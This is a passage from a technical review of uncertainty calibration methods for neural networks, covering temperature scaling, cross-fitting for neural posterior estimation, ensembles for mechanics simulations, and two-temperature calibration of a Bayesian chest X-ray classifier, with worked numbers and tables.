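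The paper doesn't report coverage before scaling, so it is harder to tell how much the temperature helped. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, T = 0.90 narrows the cones by about 5%, and coverage of 71% afterwards implies about 75% before. Yet Macias and colleagues report that the cones' median half-width fell from about 1.5° to 0.38°. A Gaussian would need a temperature of about 0.06 to shrink that much, so something else probably changed between the two measurements.

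The finished system's average direction error is 0.43°, against 0.40° for the flat-wavefront formula. Its advantage is in the stated uncertainty. The formula's own 68% regions contained the true direction only 2% to 12% of the time. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the formula because Macias and colleagues left out an extra variance term that its developers describe for wavefronts that are not quite flat.

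The calibration showers came from the same simulator as the training showers. The simulated antennas have random clock errors of 5 nanoseconds but no hardware delays, for example, so coverage on real showers could differ.

### Correct widths around inaccurate means

Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, shows what correcting the width of a predicted distribution can and cannot recover. Neural posterior estimation trains a network on simulated examples of hidden quantities and the measurements they produce. Given new measurements, the network outputs a distribution over the hidden quantities.

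One of Regier's test problems has 200 hidden values, each drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 and measured with noise of variance 0.25. The exact posterior for each value is a Gaussian with variance 0.2, so one can measure any method's error against it.

Ordinary training on 10,000 simulated pairs gave over-confident predictions. Regier found a mean squared standardised residual of 1.095, when it should be 1. This quantity sets the scaling factor in the regression version of the method. Regier then multiplied all the predicted standard deviations by a single factor, fitted on 10,000 new simulations. The change in the residuals implies that the factor was about 1.045.

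The table gives the log-likelihood summed over the 200 values, where higher is better.

| Method | Mean squared standardised residual | Mean squared error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.095 | 0.234 | −141.30 |
| Ordinary training, one fitted factor | 1.002 | 0.234 | −140.88 |
| Average of ten ordinary networks | 0.890 | 0.212 | −134.79 |
| Cross-fitting | 0.993 | 0.212 | −128.42 |
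| Exact answer | 1 | 0.200 | −122.84 |

The factor corrected the width almost perfectly, but the log-likelihood rose by only 0.42. This matches the formula for a Gaussian's NLL. If A is the mean squared standardised residual, the best single factor raises the log-likelihood by (A − 1 − log A)/2 per value. With A = 1.095 and 200 values, that is 0.42 in total. The NLL is nearly flat around its minimum, so a width that is off by 5% barely increases it.

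Most of the remaining loss comes from the means, which the factor does not change. If the network kept its means, with their mean squared error of 0.234, and gave every value a variance of exactly 0.234, it would be calibrated and would score about −138.5. That is still 15.7 below the exact answer, compared with an original gap of 18.5. The network failed to extract some of the information that the measurements contain about the hidden values, and a wider distribution reflects the resulting errors without correcting them.

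Regier's cross-fitting recovers more because it changes the training. It splits the simulations into ten parts and, for each part, trains networks on the other nine to predict only the mean. The version in the table averages three such networks per part. Another network then learns the widths from the errors on the parts left out. Ordinary training learns the mean and the width from the same examples, and the errors on those examples are too small because the network has partly memorised them. A temperature must be fitted on held-out data for the same reason.

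Averaging ten ordinary networks raised the score by 6.5, about fifteen times the gain from the fitted factor, and left the prediction under-confident. The averaged prediction's means were as accurate as those from cross-fitting, but it scored 6.4 lower, so its distribution could have been improved. Regier did not fit a factor to the average, though doing so would have been the closest equivalent here to pool-then-calibrate.

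The 10,000 simulations used to fit the factor would probably have helped more as training data. Ordinary training on 30,000 pairs reached −129.37, up from −141.30 on 10,000. These losses are specific to problems with many unknowns and few simulations. With two hidden values instead of 200, ordinary training scored −1.24 against −1.23 for the exact answer, which left almost no room for improvement. Regier tried the fitted factor only on the 200-value problem.

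### Buckling columns and cracks

*Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune, 2022) found ensemble averaging more dependable than temperature scaling in tests on seven datasets from computer simulations of structures under load. In three datasets, a network predicts whether a column of uneven stiffness stays stable when compressed. In another three, it predicts whether an irregular column buckles to the left or right. In the last, it predicts which pixels in a 64×64 image of a material with hard inclusions are damaged by a spreading crack.

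In one study, researchers trained ten networks per dataset and fitted temperatures by minimising NLL, with 1,000 held-out samples for each of the left-or-right datasets and for the cracks. Averaging the networks' predictions without temperature scaling lowered both the error and the ECE on all seven datasets. Temperature scaling of single networks lowered the ECE a little for left-or-right buckling but raised it for the cracks. It only sometimes helped ensembles, and for the cracks, scaling the members before averaging was much worse than not scaling.

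Mohammadzadeh and colleagues suggest that class imbalance may explain the last result, since only 2.88% of the pixels are damaged. This could happen because the temperature is fitted to minimise NLL, while the result is scored by ECE. Suppose the network is 99.9% confident and 99.9% accurate on the 97% of pixels that are easy, but 85% confident and 60% accurate on the other 3%, which lie near the crack.

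Minimising NLL gives T = 1.17, which lowers confidence by 3.4 points on the difficult pixels and by 0.17 points on the easy ones. This improves calibration on the difficult pixels but worsens it on the easy ones, which were already calibrated. Because there are 32 times as many easy pixels, the ECE rises from 0.75% to 0.81% even though the NLL falls. The effect in this example is too small to explain a large rise by itself. Scaling the members before averaging also removes over-confidence that averaging would otherwise have offset.

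The results differ from those of Rahaman and Thiery, who found that scaling after averaging helped consistently. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues point this out and warn that their findings may not carry over to other data. Training may explain part of the difference. Rahaman and Thiery mostly used very few examples and mixup, which left their ensembles badly under-confident, while the mechanics networks were trained on 10,000 or 20,000 examples without mixup. The sizes of the effects are hard to compare because the mechanics paper plots its ECEs without giving the numbers.

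### Two temperatures for chest X-rays

In *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) trained a Bayesian network to sort chest X-rays into pneumonia, COVID-19 and no finding. They used mean-field variational inference with 39,580 training images, and averaged over 80 sampled networks for each prediction. They wanted doctors to be able to use a prediction's entropy to decide whether to check it.

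Two predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. With three classes and a confidence of 60%, the entropy is 0.67 if the other 40% all goes to one class and 0.95 if it is split evenly. Xu and colleagues set the target entropy to the lowest value possible at the given confidence for predictions with more than 90% confidence, and to the highest possible value for all others. They added a term to the training loss that pushes confidence above 90% for correct answers and below 90% for wrong ones, and pulls the entropy towards the target.

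A single temperature applied after training cannot fully meet the target, because it either softens or sharpens every prediction, while the target requires confident predictions to become sharper and doubtful ones softer. The researchers therefore fitted two temperatures on 8,479 validation images, 0.874 for predictions above roughly 90% confidence and 2.991 for the rest. Between 90% and 92.3%, the choice of temperature depends on the entropy. They divided the logits of each sampled network by the chosen temperature and then averaged the probabilities.

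| | Accuracy | Accuracy-versus-uncertainty score | Entropy of wrong answers minus entropy of right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 95% | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| With the extra loss | 97% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| With the extra loss and two temperatures | 97% | 0.95 | 0.58 |

The score in the middle column is the share of predictions that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. Most of the gain came from the loss function. The temperatures added 0.05 to the score and reduced the average distance from the target entropy by 57%.

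I would not read much into the score of 0.95, in a hospital or elsewhere, because a network that was certain about every image, including the 3% it got wrong, would score 0.97.

 

A more basic weakness is that the fit never uses the labels, because the distance from the target entropy depends only on the predictions. The two temperatures would be the same even if the network were wrong far more often. They also give similar predictions very different confidences. If all the sampled networks agree, a prediction of 89% with the rest split evenly becomes 56%, while one of 93% becomes 96%. The procedure doesn't check whether the predictions lowered to 56% are right 56% of the time, and the X-ray results don't include ECE.

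The strongest evidence for the two temperatures comes from 8,500 X-rays of conditions the network had no class for, such as a collapsed lung. A useful entropy should be higher for these than for ordinary test images. In random pairs with one image of each kind, the unfamiliar image had the higher entropy 71.1% of the time before the temperatures were applied and 74.2% after. Xu and colleagues did not try a single temperature on the same network, so it is unknown how much of this gain depends on the second.
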